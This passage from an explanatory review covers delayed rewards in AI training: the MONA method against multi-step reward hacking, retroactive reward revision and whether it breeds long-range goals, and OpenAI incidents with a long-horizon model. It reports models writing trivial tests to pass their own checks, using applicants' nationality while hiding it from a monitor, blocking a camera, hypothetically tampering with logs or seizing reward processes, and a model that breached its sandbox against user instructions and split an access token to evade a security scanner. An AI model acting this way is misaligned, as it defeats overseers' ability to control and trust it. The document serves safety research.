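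The reward comes from the real final profit, so the model can't earn it just by looking productive. But it is an imperfect stand-in for average profit, since beating the recorded run by $1 counts as much as beating it by $5,000. A strategy that wins by $100 in 60% of cases and loses by $5,000 in the rest would earn more reward than one that wins by $1,000 half the time and loses by $100 otherwise. Bansal and colleagues chose this reward because, when they trained on dollar amounts, crashed runs counted as a loss of $65,000, which made every surviving run in the same group look excellent, however poor it was.

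Training also started no earlier than day 60, so it never gave credit for decisions in the first two months. On the test business, the trained model kept too little stock and spent $11,868 per run on emergency purchases, compared with $4,190 for GPT-6 Astra, the best of the leading models. Bansal and colleagues blame this partly on a rule in their instructions that limited stock. They propose starting from earlier mornings next, which would make each result take longer and vary more by chance.

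### Do long tasks need long feedback?

Some AI researchers think the shortage of late rewards hardly matters, because almost every long task offers plenty of early feedback if you know what to look for. For example, a manager can see within a week whether a new supplier delivers on time. These researchers think long-range planning is mostly short pieces of reasoning about distant events, and that a model can learn this reasoning from short tasks. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is more concerned about the shortage, because training on distant results takes a long time and there may be few of them. But he notes in a later comment that judging a long-term plan needn't be a long-term task, since someone could do it in five minutes for a small, immediate reward.

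Barak and Edelman argue in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over by playing "3-dimensional chess"* that short-term goals suit current training methods better because developers can grade the results. They also expect skill at long-range planning to give less advantage, because the world becomes unpredictable beyond a certain point, even for a clever planner. If they are right, models lose little if developers train them mainly on short-term feedback. *Takes on automating alignment* observes that models already do well on long tasks when they have a metric to improve, but warns that such metrics easily lead to reward hacking.

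The opposing view is that distant results contain information that early signals lack. Forming a new concept or coming to understand a field may take months, and the work may show little measurable progress until it succeeds. In the wholesale experiment, a more concrete example, the daily scores rose while the business did worse. The experiment can't show how common such cases are, because Bansal and colleagues deliberately selected delayed effects that would do substantial damage, keeping 18 of 42 candidate tasks.

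The same experiment also supports the first view. The scripted buyer, without training on 90-day results, beat every model using only information that the models could also see. In one run, a Gemini model protected two customers on the second day. By the tenth, it noticed that their orders had held steady while those of the other four had halved, and it protected those four that morning. The early signals were available, but the scripted buyer's rules came from wholesalers, who presumably learned them from years of late results.

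Much of the disagreement is therefore about who knows which early signals matter, and how they learned this. Fu and colleagues identify the signals from a worked solution, and Jiang and colleagues from attempts that succeeded. Once developers have a reliable early signal, they can use it at every step without waiting. In a new field, they may have to wait for late results to learn which signals are reliable, and check them again after training has changed the model's behaviour. In *Recursive forecasting*, Arun suggests replacing one distant forecast with a chain of short ones, each soon checked against a later forecast. However, an error shared by all the forecasts would go undetected until the final outcome.

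People also disagree about how many late results a model needs. *Reward button alignment* rejects the idea that reinforcement learning always takes millions of rewarded attempts. It gives the examples that people reached the moon without millions of practice landings, and that one good meal is enough to make someone plan a return to the restaurant. These examples show that efficient learning is possible, but not that today's methods can achieve it, because the essay is about hypothetical AI systems that learn more like brains do. People and language models also both bring a lot of earlier learning to such tasks, which may reduce the number of new results they need.

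With current methods, it would be hard to confirm the improvement outside a simulation. If the improvement of $1,489 is real and results vary as much as they did in the test, Bansal and colleagues would need about 28 runs of each version to put it two standard errors above zero. For a single real wholesaler, that would take almost seven years of trading with each version, and nobody could return the business to an earlier day and try again. Some safety researchers would leave later rewards out of the training objective even when they are available.

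## Short-sighted optimization with far-sighted approval: the MONA experiments

A model trained on later rewards can learn to rig them in advance. If it writes the tests for its own code, for example, it can write easy ones. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to remove this incentive. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), credits each action with its immediate reward and an overseer's estimate of its future usefulness, but not with what happens later. In three experiments at Google DeepMind, models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to cheat over several steps, while models trained with MONA did not. Models cheated again when the researchers let the overseer's estimate depend on outcomes.

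### The two objectives

Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action a, taken in situation s_i, with its own reward and all the rewards that follow until the last step T. MONA replaces the later rewards with an approval score:

$$\text{Ordinary:}\quad \max_a\; r(s_i,a)+\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

$$\text{MONA:}\quad \max_a\; r^{I}(s_i,a)+r^{A}(s_i,a)$$

Here r^I is the immediate reward and r^A is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The idea comes largely from Paul Christiano, who proposed "approval-directed agents" in 2014.

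The *optimization horizon* is how far in the future a reward can come and still be credited to an action. It is separate from how far ahead the overseer looks. A manager choosing a factory site may think about the next thirty years and still answer the same afternoon. In MONA, the optimization horizon is one step, but the overseer can look as far ahead as they are able to. Ordinary reinforcement learning has a long horizon and can do without a far-sighted overseer, because later rewards reflect the action's consequences.

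MONA's approval scores can make a cheat less rewarding than honest work. Potential-based shaping also gives bonuses for partial progress, but they cancel when rewards are added up across steps, so the best policy stays the same even if it is a cheat. MONA never adds up the rewards of different steps, so its approval scores don't cancel.

### Cheating in one step or in several

In *single-step reward hacking*, one bad action earns a high reward, as when a chatbot flatters its user. In *multi-step reward hacking*, the high reward depends on at least two actions, none of which would be enough alone. For example, writing easy tests earns little reward by itself, and careless code fails serious tests, but writing easy tests and then careless code that passes them earns the full reward.

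Farquhar and colleagues think multi-step reward hacking will be harder to catch. A longer sequence offers more ways to cheat, and its early steps can undermine the evaluation of later ones. It can also lead to situations no person has seen before, where nobody can tell whether a high reward is deserved.

Suppose a model writes tests and then code. The tests earn a small reward for being correct, and the code earns a larger one for passing them:

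| | Careful tests | Easy tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Reward for the code | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Credit for writing the tests, ordinary training | 0.69 | 1.08 |
| Credit for writing the tests, MONA | 0.09 | 0.08 |

MONA favours careful tests over the easy ones that ordinary training favours. The overseer doesn't have to recognize that the easy tests are a trick, as long as they look slightly worse to it.

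Theorem 3.1 in the paper generalizes this. An objective gives a policy a *control incentive* over something if influencing it could raise the reward that counts for the current action. Ordinary training gives the policy a control incentive over every later situation and reward, while MONA gives it one only over the immediate result, the immediate reward and the approval. The proof uses a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effects. An incentive exists only if the arrows lead from the action, through the thing in question, to a reward that counts. Under MONA no later reward counts, so no such path passes through later situations or rewards.

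Even under the theorem, the policy still has an incentive to mislead the overseer about the current action. The theorem also describes what training rewards, which may differ from what the policy does. The first step of a multi-step cheat might happen to look good, or the model might have learned goals that training never rewarded. Farquhar and colleagues accept both possibilities and say MONA comes with no guarantee.

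### Three tasks that invite cheating

In each task the researchers gave both methods the same feedback. The difference was whether training carried later rewards back to earlier actions.

In the coding task, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model, first wrote ten tests for a short programming problem. A second copy of the model graded the tests for validity and correctness, but not for how much of the problem they covered. The first model then wrote code and earned up to 1 point, depending on the share of its own tests the code passed. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much. Because the model was already good at such problems, the researchers told it to act as a bad programmer so that it had room to improve.

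Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training produced higher scores than MONA on the model's own tests and lower scores on a separate set of good tests. After about 500 steps of ordinary training, a model asked to sort a list wrote the same test ten times, using a list that was already in order, and its code returned the list unchanged. The MONA model called Python's sorting function.

In an interview with David Lindner, one of the researchers, Filan (2025) asked why MONA should avoid easy tests. Easy tests are correct, so a grader that checked only correctness would give them full marks. Lindner replied that the grader probably also favoured more thorough tests, although its instructions didn't mention this, and that the team hadn't tried a reward for correctness alone. He considers the grader a fair model of a person who finds ten identical tests odd without knowing what is wrong with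 them. That seems reasonable, but the result then depends on the overseer preferring the honest approach at least slightly. If both kinds of test scored the same, MONA would give the model no reason to choose either, and the model's choice would depend on its initial habits.

In the coding task, the model could also cheat in a single step by writing code that listed the expected answer to each test. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long code, typically between 0.2 and 1 point. The penalty probably made the multi-step cheat more attractive, since trivial code is short.

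In the loan task, the model had to rewrite an application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it from the rewrite alone. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers created synthetic data in which nationality predicted the rewarded decision perfectly, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. With 1 point for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4 points per decision (0.7 − 0.3).

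The model trained the ordinary way scored well above that, with almost no penalties from the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality in the applications, its performance dropped sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. The MONA model scored about 0.4, and the same change had no effect on it. In one run the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the model was rewarded for mentioning nationality. Ordinary training still produced a model that used nationality without mentioning it, so the monitor can't have caused the concealment. The researchers suspect that the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training.

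The third task was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. Each box pushed into the hole earned 1 point, and the episode ended when the camera saw a box go in. The researchers wanted one box in the hole, but an agent could score twice by first blocking the camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, calculated how often this happened from data the original team released for a version with a small neural network. With ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of episodes and did the task as intended in 7.7%. With MONA, it never cheated and did the task as intended in 99.9%.

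MONA might have worked only because the agent never came across the cheat. To rule this out, Farquhar and colleagues started training from a policy that always cheated, and the policy unlearned the cheat under MONA. A fourth task, in which two models bid against each other in auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the bidders to collude, but it didn't, so there was no collusion for MONA to prevent.

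The experiments also show that feedback on every step doesn't prevent cheating by itself. The ordinary runs in the coding and loan tasks also included a judgement of the first step, but training added the final reward, which outweighed that judgement.

### How good the overseer has to be

In the grid experiment, the researchers calculated an ideal approval score from a policy that did the task properly, then added random noise to imitate a worse overseer. They also lengthened the optimization horizon, so an action got credit for the rewards of the next few steps as well as for approval.

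With accurate approval, the agent did the task properly at a horizon of one step. With noisier approval, it needed a longer horizon to succeed reliably, but if the horizon was too long, it learned to block the camera. Even when the noise was large, the agent performed well without cheating at some horizons in between. Removing approval led to less cheating than very noisy approval, but the agent then needed a longer horizon to learn the task at all. When blocking the camera took two or three boxes instead of one, longer horizons were safe.

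Finding a safe horizon was easy here because the researchers could see every cheat. MONA is meant for cases where nobody can, and Farquhar and colleagues concede that developers would then have to choose the horizon cautiously. Random noise is also a milder fault than consistent bias, which a short horizon does not correct.

### When approval depends on outcomes

In Section 4.4 of the paper, the researchers tested a seemingly sensible way to improve approval by checking what an action leads to. They returned to the loan task and kept the one-step horizon. After the model rewrote an application, a second model, which stayed fixed during training, read the rewrite and made the decision. The reward for that decision became the approval for the rewrite. The first model quickly learned to write versions that led the second to use nationality, and changing the nationality in the applications again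 changed the decisions.

The formulas show why. Suppose the overseer sets approval equal to the later rewards that the action leads to on average:

$$r^{A}(s_i,a)=\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\Big]$$

Putting this into the MONA objective makes it identical to the ordinary objective. Training formally looks only one step ahead, but the approval score reintroduces the later rewards. In the loan experiment, the later reward came from another model's decision, so the policy couldn't coordinate with its own future actions, but it could still learn what swayed the other model.

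This matters for any scheme that adds late outcomes to early rewards, including one that corrects a provisional reward months afterwards. Suppose a model reorganizes a company's helpline and also drafts the survey that will measure customer satisfaction. A manager reads the survey before it goes out and scores neutral questions at 0.7 and leading ones at 0.6. Six months later, measured satisfaction is 0.6 with the neutral questions and 0.9 with the leading ones. If the company adds the late result with weight w, the totals are

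$$R_{\text{neutral}}=0.7+0.6w\qquad R_{\text{leading}}=0.6+0.9w$$

Leading questions score higher once w is above one third. Treating the survey as a one-step task doesn't help, because the reward for that step already includes the result that the questions distorted. If an outside firm wrote the survey, the late figure would be much safer to use, so the delay isn't the cause either. But developers have to know that the policy can't influence the measurement, which is difficult when the policy has had six months to act.

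Farquhar and colleagues list six ways of producing approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

1. The overseer imagines finishing the task personally and approves actions that would help.
2. The overseer judges how useful the action will be to the model, without seeing what the model does next.
3. The overseer asks a better predictor, such as a research team or a prediction market.
4. The overseer finishes the task in a simulation or in reality, and the result determines the approval.
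5. The model finishes the task in a simulation.
6. The model finishes the task in reality, which amounts to ordinary reinforcement learning.

The main language-model experiments used the second method, which the researchers expect to be the right choice in many cases. The first method is more restrictive because the overseer must be able to complete the plan, and recognizing a good plan is often easier than carrying one out. The failed loan experiment is an example of the fourth method.

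In the third method, approval can depend on outcomes even though it is given before they happen. Traders might notice that a loan summary will lead to a high reward and bid up its price, without telling anyone that the reward comes from a cheat. Rewarding a model for raising a trained forecaster's predictions has the same weakness, even if the forecaster is accurate.

A human overseer may do something similar. Richard Ngo argued in 2020 that people approve of an action by imagining its results, so a result that would fool them later can also fool them in advance. Filan argued that this is dangerous when the overseer knows enough to predict the good result but not enough to see how it comes about. An overseer who can't foresee the high reward won't approve the setup, and one who sees the whole scheme will reject it. Lindner agreed but thought the dangerous cases were unlikely. Filan suggested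 one that seems fairly ordinary, in which the AI sets up a company and the overseer can predict that it will make a profit but not that it will do so dishonestly.

### Hindsight or foresight

Liang and colleagues, who studied shopping advice, recommend the opposite approach of showing raters a simulated outcome before they rate. An early guess about the future, which is MONA's solution, caused the problem in their experiment. Farquhar and colleagues reply that hindsight deals with sycophancy, a single-step hack, but can bring back multi-step hacks. For future models with superhuman abilities, they think it safer to keep outcomes out of the reward and reduce sycophancy in other ways, such as giving raters better tools.

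The two proposals have the same underlying aim, which is to stop the policy from influencing the evidence used to judge it. They differ in which evidence they distrust. In the shop, the chatbot could change what customers believed about a television but not whether it had the feature they needed, so the outcome was the better evidence. In the coding task, the model wrote the tests and could therefore change what the outcome measured, so a judgement made beforehand was better. Whether to use hindsight or foresight then depends on what the policy can influence:

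| | The policy can't influence the measured outcome | The policy can influence the measured outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The judge can check the output independently | Either method can work | Approval in advance |
| The judge has to believe what the policy says | Hindsight | Neither is enough alone |

The last case is probably common in long projects, where a model may both do the work and write the reports on it. Developers would then need a judge with independent information or a measurement the model can't control.

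The loan experiment is weaker evidence against hindsight in general than it may seem, because its outcome was a deliberately wrong reward that favored using nationality. In the shop, the outcome measured what the customer needed. Simulation also removes some of the danger. A model that finishes a task only in a simulator has no incentive to exploit parts of the real world that the simulator leaves out. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this benefit, though they think this use of simulation gives up most of what MONA offers.

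MONA wouldn't have fixed the problem in the shop if the customer's immediate rating had served as approval, because the false claim about the television would still have earned a high score. An overseer who could read the product listing would have caught the false claim.

### What short-sighted training gives up

MONA can't teach a strategy whose value the overseer doesn't see at any step. The researchers' example is Move 37, which DeepMind's AlphaGo played in 2016 against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players. Experts first took it for a mistake and later called it brilliant, so an overseer who shared their first impression would have scored it badly. In Go, the final result can't be misleading, so training on it adds no safety risk. In a task with a flawed reward, a move that baffles the experts might be brilliant or a cheat they haven't understood.

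Filan, who follows computer Go, thinks the example overstates the loss. Commentators found Move 37 unusual but soon saw some sense in it, and people can often understand a strange opening move by looking ten moves ahead. He suggested training a Go program on approval from a strong amateur and measuring how far it surpasses the amateur. This would be a good test because Go has an undisputed final score.

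In theory, MONA can do better than copying an expert. If approval for an action equals the rewards the expert would go on to earn after it, the policy picks the action that would be best if the expert then took over. A policy that does this at every step earns at least as much as the expert, provided that training finds the best action each time. Lindner expects similar gains in research, since he often recognizes a good proposal from a student that he wouldn't have thought of himself.

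How much performance MONA loses in practice will depend on the overseer. In the wholesale simulation, the daily restocking scores that misled the model were in effect approval with too little foresight. An experienced wholesaler might have given much better approval.

MONA does not prevent reward hacking within a single step, including sycophancy, so the size of a step matters. If one step is a whole research project, the overseer may not be able to judge it. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step small enough to evaluate accurately and too small to do unacceptable harm.

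### Doubts about whether anyone would use it

When Farquhar, Lindner and Shah presented the work in a blog post, also titled *MONA*, a reader asked why AI companies weren't already training this way if it worked. The researchers answered that MONA usually lowers the measured reward, and that models at the time did little serious reward hacking. The paper advises against using MONA on the systems of early 2025 and recommends better monitoring for as long as people can detect and correct reward hacking.

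Another reader wanted results on tasks that hadn't been chosen for being easy to cheat on. The lack of such results is the most important gap in the evidence. MONA produced better code than ordinary training because the model trained the ordinary way had learned to cheat. Where ordinary training doesn't lead to cheating, MONA might do worse, and these experiments can't show by how much. Farquhar and colleagues agreed that such tests would be valuable. They had tried more realistic tasks at the start of the project but had trouble getting even ordinary multi-step training to work on language models, and most of the team has since moved to other projects.

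A third reader suggested skipping the training and letting the overseer model choose the actions. The researchers replied that performance on the real task had improved during MONA training, so the policy was learning something useful. But they didn't compare the policy with the overseer acting alone. In the coding task, the overseer was the stronger programmer because only the policy was instructed to do badly.

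There has been little experimental follow-up. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) includes MONA among methods for dealing with deceptive agents. Heath, an independent researcher, tested learned approval on the camera task. He trained one simple model to predict whether an action was part of intended behaviour and another to predict whether it was part of cheating, and used the difference between their predictions as approval. In the best run the agent never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time.

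Heath warns that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. His runs had at most 3,072 training steps, compared with about a million in the original, and he ran most settings only once. With more training, the agent might learn the task or learn to cheat. His overseer also learned from labelled examples of cheating, which developers wouldn't have for a cheat that nobody can recognize.

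## Revising rewards after the fact: does late feedback create long-range goals?

MONA keeps later outcomes out of an action's reward. The opposite approach keeps adding them to the reward as they become known. This idea comes from the online discussion of Ajeya Cotra's 2022 essay *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI*. Cotra imagines a company, Magma, using human feedback to train a model, Alex, on many kinds of task, and she argues that this would probably lead to an AI takeover. A reader objected that Magma, racing its rivals, would prefer training it could do quickly, so Alex would end up more short-sighted than the people running the company.

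Cotra probably wrote the reply, since the objection was addressed to the essay's author. The proposal was for Magma to give each output its best-guess reward immediately and keep editing that reward as more information comes in. Training would be just as fast, and the model would still learn from long-run results. According to the reply, this is close to the default, because it should make a model better at planning and more likely to pass behavioural safety tests. The reader then wondered whether it would make Alex care about outcomes months away, which sounded to them fairly close to a major danger.

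### One plan, three rewards

Suppose a model writes a business plan and an evaluator gives it 0.7 today. After a quarter, sales are poor and the evaluator lowers the reward to 0.4. After a year the product has found its customers, and the reward rises to 0.9. Other plans for the same prompt average 0.6 throughout. In a simple algorithm, the plan y changes the model's parameters by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\,(R-0.6)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

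where η is the learning rate and the last factor is the direction that makes the plan more likely. When the reward changes, the developer only has to apply the difference between the new reward and the old one:

| | Reward | Lead over the average | Correction to apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 0.7 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| After a quarter | 0.4 | −0.2 | −0.3 |
| After a year | 0.9 | +0.3 | +0.5 |

The corrections add up to +0.3, which is what the plan would have earned if the developer had waited a year. In the meantime, though, the model's total reward for a good plan is negative for nine months. If training ends during those months, the model is left trained against the plan.

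The three corrections add up to exactly the right total only if the model stays the same, because the direction that makes the plan more likely depends on the current parameters. The standard correction for old outputs weights them by how much their probability has changed, which is unreliable for long texts. If each of the plan's 500 tokens has become 1% less likely, the revision gets only 0.7% of its normal weight, and if each has become 1% more likely, it gets about 145 times its normal weight. A developer can cap these weights or ignore them, but then the total is no longer right. Restarting from a saved copy of the model would avoid this problem.

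A training run as fast as DeepSeek's would end long before the first revision, so the revised reward would usually go to a successor of the model that wrote the plan. Reusing a stored plan takes little compute, since nobody has to generate it again.

Comparing the plans is a bigger problem. A company can carry out only one of sixteen plans, so the other fifteen keep their provisional rewards. Suppose those rewards average 0.6, and the chosen plan scores 0.9 after a year in which a boom would have raised every plan's result by 0.2. The fair average is then 0.8, and the plan's real lead is 0.1. A developer who still uses 0.6 calculates a lead of 0.3 and reinforces the plan three times as strongly as the real lead warrants.

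### From a late reward to a far-sighted model

The worry about long-range goals rests on a chain of four claims:

1. Information that arrives late sets the reward.
2. Policies that take late effects into account therefore earn more.
3. Training favours those policies.
4. Their concern for late effects extends past the last date on which anyone computes a reward.

Late information sets the reward only if developers collect it and keep training the model. The delays in published experiments have been short. Even Han and colleagues rewarded their forecasting models after only a day. A company with millions of users could collect late results more easily than a research team, but only for a small share of outputs.

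Taking late effects into account increases a model's reward only when the model can predict them and the first score misses them. Even then, a policy can benefit from late information without thinking about the future, as the scripted buyer in the wholesale simulation did by following fixed rules. A model might similarly learn from revised rewards that plans with a cash reserve do better, and put a reserve in every plan. Such rules don't cover unfamiliar problems, where working out the consequences should earn a higher reward.

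Training favours policies that write better plans, but it is much less clear that it makes a model *want* the late outcome. In a reply in *All of Ajeya Cotra's Comments + Replies*, a reader called cfoster0 points out that a model can't observe its reward when it makes a decision, because the reward depends on the decision and may not have a value yet. The model can observe other things, such as a finish line straight ahead, so training is likely to attach its motivation to those first. After that, learning to predict the reward gives it no reason to change what it cares about. The objection seems stronger for a reward that someone will edit in a year. A planner might come to favour detailed budgets, which it can see, over next year's profits.

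Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, thinks the disagreement is about how much pressure training must apply before a model learns goals only abstractly related to its data. He notes that people tend strongly to have goals about things they can observe directly. Cotra answers that her essay also covers models that care about something other than reward, as long as pursuing it led to high reward in training.

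A more specific defence in the same discussion is that updating a model towards behaviour that looks good a year later might work by making the model care slightly more about its long-run reward, or about something that comes with it. This convinced one critic that models would learn to value things over longer periods, but the critic still doubted that the result would be anything more sinister than a long-term wish to make people smile.

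The last claim in the chain is the weakest. Suppose revisions stop after a year, and selling the company's machines in month eleven raises the reward from 0.8 to 0.9 but ruins the second year. A policy that optimizes only for the first year sells the machines and earns more than one that optimizes for the indefinite future and keeps them, so training favors the first policy. Where such conflicts never come up, both policies earn the same reward, and which one the model learns depends on which is easier to learn. Leaving the final date open doesn't change this much, because every model has some last update, after which revisions can't affect it.

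A model could still do harm before the last revision. Someone in the discussion of the essay worried that a model could accept low rewards for a while, take control of the data centre and then raise its own rewards. In the essay's *Appendices*, published on Cold Takes, Cotra describes a less dramatic version, in which Alex alters the logs of its actions before human evaluators read them. Revising rewards for a year gives a model more time for such tampering than scoring it within the hour. It could also encourage multi-step cheating, which returned when the MONA researchers let approval depend on outcomes.

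Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) studied a related hazard in theory. They show that an agent optimizing a reward function while still learning that function may deliberately steer the learning in one direction or refuse to learn. Unlike that agent, a language model doesn't necessarily plan around its own training. If it did, an evaluator whose verdict stays open for a year would be an obvious thing to influence.

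### Long episodes, and short ones with a long view

Carlsmith examined the link between training and long-range goals in *Scheming AIs*, a 2023 report about whether models might fake good behaviour during training to gain power later. Goals that reach beyond the episode would give a model a motive to do so. *Two concepts of an episode (Section 2.2.1 of Scheming AIs)* defines "episode" in an unusual way, as the whole period whose events directly affect the training updates. If a model writes a plan in an hour and a developer revises its reward a year later, the behaviour lasts an hour, but the episode and the optimization horizon both extend to a year.

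He distinguishes two ways of getting a model to pursue distant results. A developer can train on long episodes, for instance by basing the reward on what happens over a full month, or keep episodes short and reward behaviour that *looks* likely to bring about the distant result. Retroactive revision uses both, since the provisional 0.7 is a guess about the future and the later 0.4 and 0.9 depend on what happened.

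Carlsmith finds it reassuring that even a month-long episode is far from forever. No training process can punish a model for ignoring the state of distant galaxies in the year five trillion. Training does penalize a model that gives up reward this month for something later, though not one that behaves well strategically to protect that later goal. This holds whether an episode lasts five minutes or a year.

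He still thinks longer episodes raise the risk somewhat. A model trained on them gets practice at reasoning about distant consequences and predicting them, so it would have less left to learn before it could pursue a far-reaching goal, if it acquired one. He also has a hazy intuition that a model trained to care about a year is more likely than one trained to care about five minutes to extend its concern indefinitely, though he admits he can't justify it. And a model that wants only reward within the month already has a motive to help seize control of the reward process, if doing so would increase its reward before the month ends.

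He has different worries about short episodes that are rewarded for their predicted long-term results. The developer is deliberately trying to create a goal that extends beyond the episode, and the episode's length doesn't limit how far. The evaluator's predictions are also less precise than actual results. A plan may look likely to make a company successful in three years, while the evaluator can't tell whether it will also harm people outside the company. A reward given after three years could take that harm into account. Late feedback is safer in this respect because it distinguishes between long-term goals that look the same in advance.

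The attempt may also fail, leaving a model that cares about pleasing the evaluator today. If it succeeds, faking may bring the model little benefit. Carlsmith compares the model to an employee whose supervisor is very good at judging what will be profitable and hard to manipulate. The employee does at least as well in reviews by working for profit as by studying the supervisor.

Developers may be able to get far-sighted work from a model that cares only about immediate reward. In Carlsmith's example, someone wants to make a billion dollars within a year, legally and ethically, but doesn't know how. An AI that cares only about the immediate reward for each suggestion could still help if the person can recognize a good next step. MONA tries to do something similar with advance approval. If the person can be fooled, the AI will produce plans that look good but don't work, which is bad but different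 from producing plans designed to give the AI power.

Carlsmith gives several reasons to doubt that this will be enough. Some tasks may be too hard for people to check, and developers may be unable to control how far ahead a model's goals reach. Someone could fairly easily turn a powerful, short-sighted system into a dangerous one with long-range goals. Companies might also find that training directly for distant results works better, and he expects strong commercial pressure to do so, since people want profit next year as well as today. Even training a model to be harmless involves distant outcomes, because a developer wants it to refuse to help with a bomb that won't go off for ten years.

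### Shah's prediction and OpenAI's long-running model

Rohin Shah, who leads work on the safety and alignment of advanced AI at Google DeepMind, doubts that current training leads to long-range goals. In an interview that 80,000 Hours published in June 2026, he accepts that developers could easily train a model to deceive without meaning to. But he expects reinforcement learning to use attempts that last "a week or a month at most", so the natural prediction is a model that cheats to get a high score by the end of that period. He argues that a model would need much longer-range goals to want to take over the world.

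The shorter figure often attributed to Shah, a week at most, comes from the programme's summary, which the interviewer, Wiblin, posted with the recording date of December 2025. Shah himself was guessing about the future, and he allowed for a month. One reader of the transcript, reposted as *Rohin Shah on AGI safety*, was still sceptical and put three question marks after the one-week limit.

Shah says that deception learned on short tasks might generalize to long ones, so he doesn't claim that short training rules out long-range goals. He calls such generalization plausible but not what one should expect by default. He also takes little comfort from the good behaviour of today's models, since they aren't yet capable enough to pose the problems that originally worried him.

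His argument also concerns how long an attempt lasts. Revising rewards retroactively could extend the optimization horizon to a year even if no attempt took more than an hour. A developer who wanted to rely on his prediction would therefore have to limit both how long the model works and how late anyone may revise a reward.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which appeared seven weeks after the interview, describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the user told the model to post its results only on Slack, a messaging service, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public submission on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Earlier models had given up, but this one spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, the software barrier meant to keep it off the internet, and then posted on GitHub.

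In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to a problem. A security scanner detected an access token, which works like a password, and blocked the attempt. The model then split the token into two pieces, disguised them and rejoined them when the program ran. It said in both its comments to the user and its reasoning that it was doing this to get past the scanner.

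OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests from the incidents. It also added a monitor that reviews each session as a whole and can stop it. When OpenAI replayed earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the bad actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

These incidents show the model persisting in finishing a task, even against the user's restrictions, but not pursuing a goal that outlasts the task. In both cases the model was, at most, trying to submit a result or solve a problem, and OpenAI reports no case in which it sacrificed success on the task for a later goal. Part of the problem was that the model was worse at remembering instructions over long sessions, and training it to remember them kept it aligned for longer.

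OpenAI writes that such models may act over "hours, days, or even weeks", referring to how long they run when people use them. The phrase has led to speculation that OpenAI trains on attempts longer than a week, but OpenAI doesn't disclose how long the training attempts were or when their rewards arrived. Its account therefore neither confirms nor refutes Shah's prediction.

### An experiment that would help

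There is almost no direct evidence on whether late feedback creates long-range goals. Cotra, Carlsmith and Shah give arguments about what to expect from training, but no published experiment appears to have varied when rewards were last revised and then measured how far ahead the model's goals extend.

A simulated business would be a practical place to try, because a simulated year can pass in minutes. What matters for the update is which events the reward depends on, and the simulation can control that exactly. Researchers could train copies of one model on the same planning tasks under different rewards:

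- an immediate score that ignores later results
- an immediate score from a judge trying to predict the result after a year
- a provisional score revised after a simulated quarter
- a provisional score revised after a quarter and again after a year
- the same revisions, shuffled at random between plans

The shuffled version would show what the extra updates do when they carry no information about the future. Every version would need the same number of updates and several runs.

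The test would then offer choices that none of the copies had seen in training. For example, one plan might earn $100,000 in the first year, and a second might earn $90,000 in the first year and $50,000 more in the third. A user who wants the business to last would prefer the second plan, so choosing it could simply be good advice. To rule that out, the instructions would have to state that only first-year profit counts. If the copy trained on one-year revisions still chose the second plan, and did so more often than the original model and the shuffled copy, its goals would have spread beyond the period covered by its instructions and rewards. By varying the amounts and dates, researchers could measure how much first-year profit it gives up for each dollar in year three, five or ten. Shah's prediction would be supported if the weight it gives to profit drops sharply after the first year,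 while a gradual decline would support the worry that its goals spread to later years.

Some test cases should also let the model influence its evaluation, for example by choosing who audits the accounts at the end of the year. A copy of the model might give no weight to year three and still pick a lenient auditor.

A positive result in a small model would show that late revision can create far-sighted behaviour. A negative result would be less informative, because a small model may be unable to predict a year ahead even when its reward depends on doing so. Before interpreting a negative result, the researchers would have to check that the revised rewards had improved the model's results after a year.
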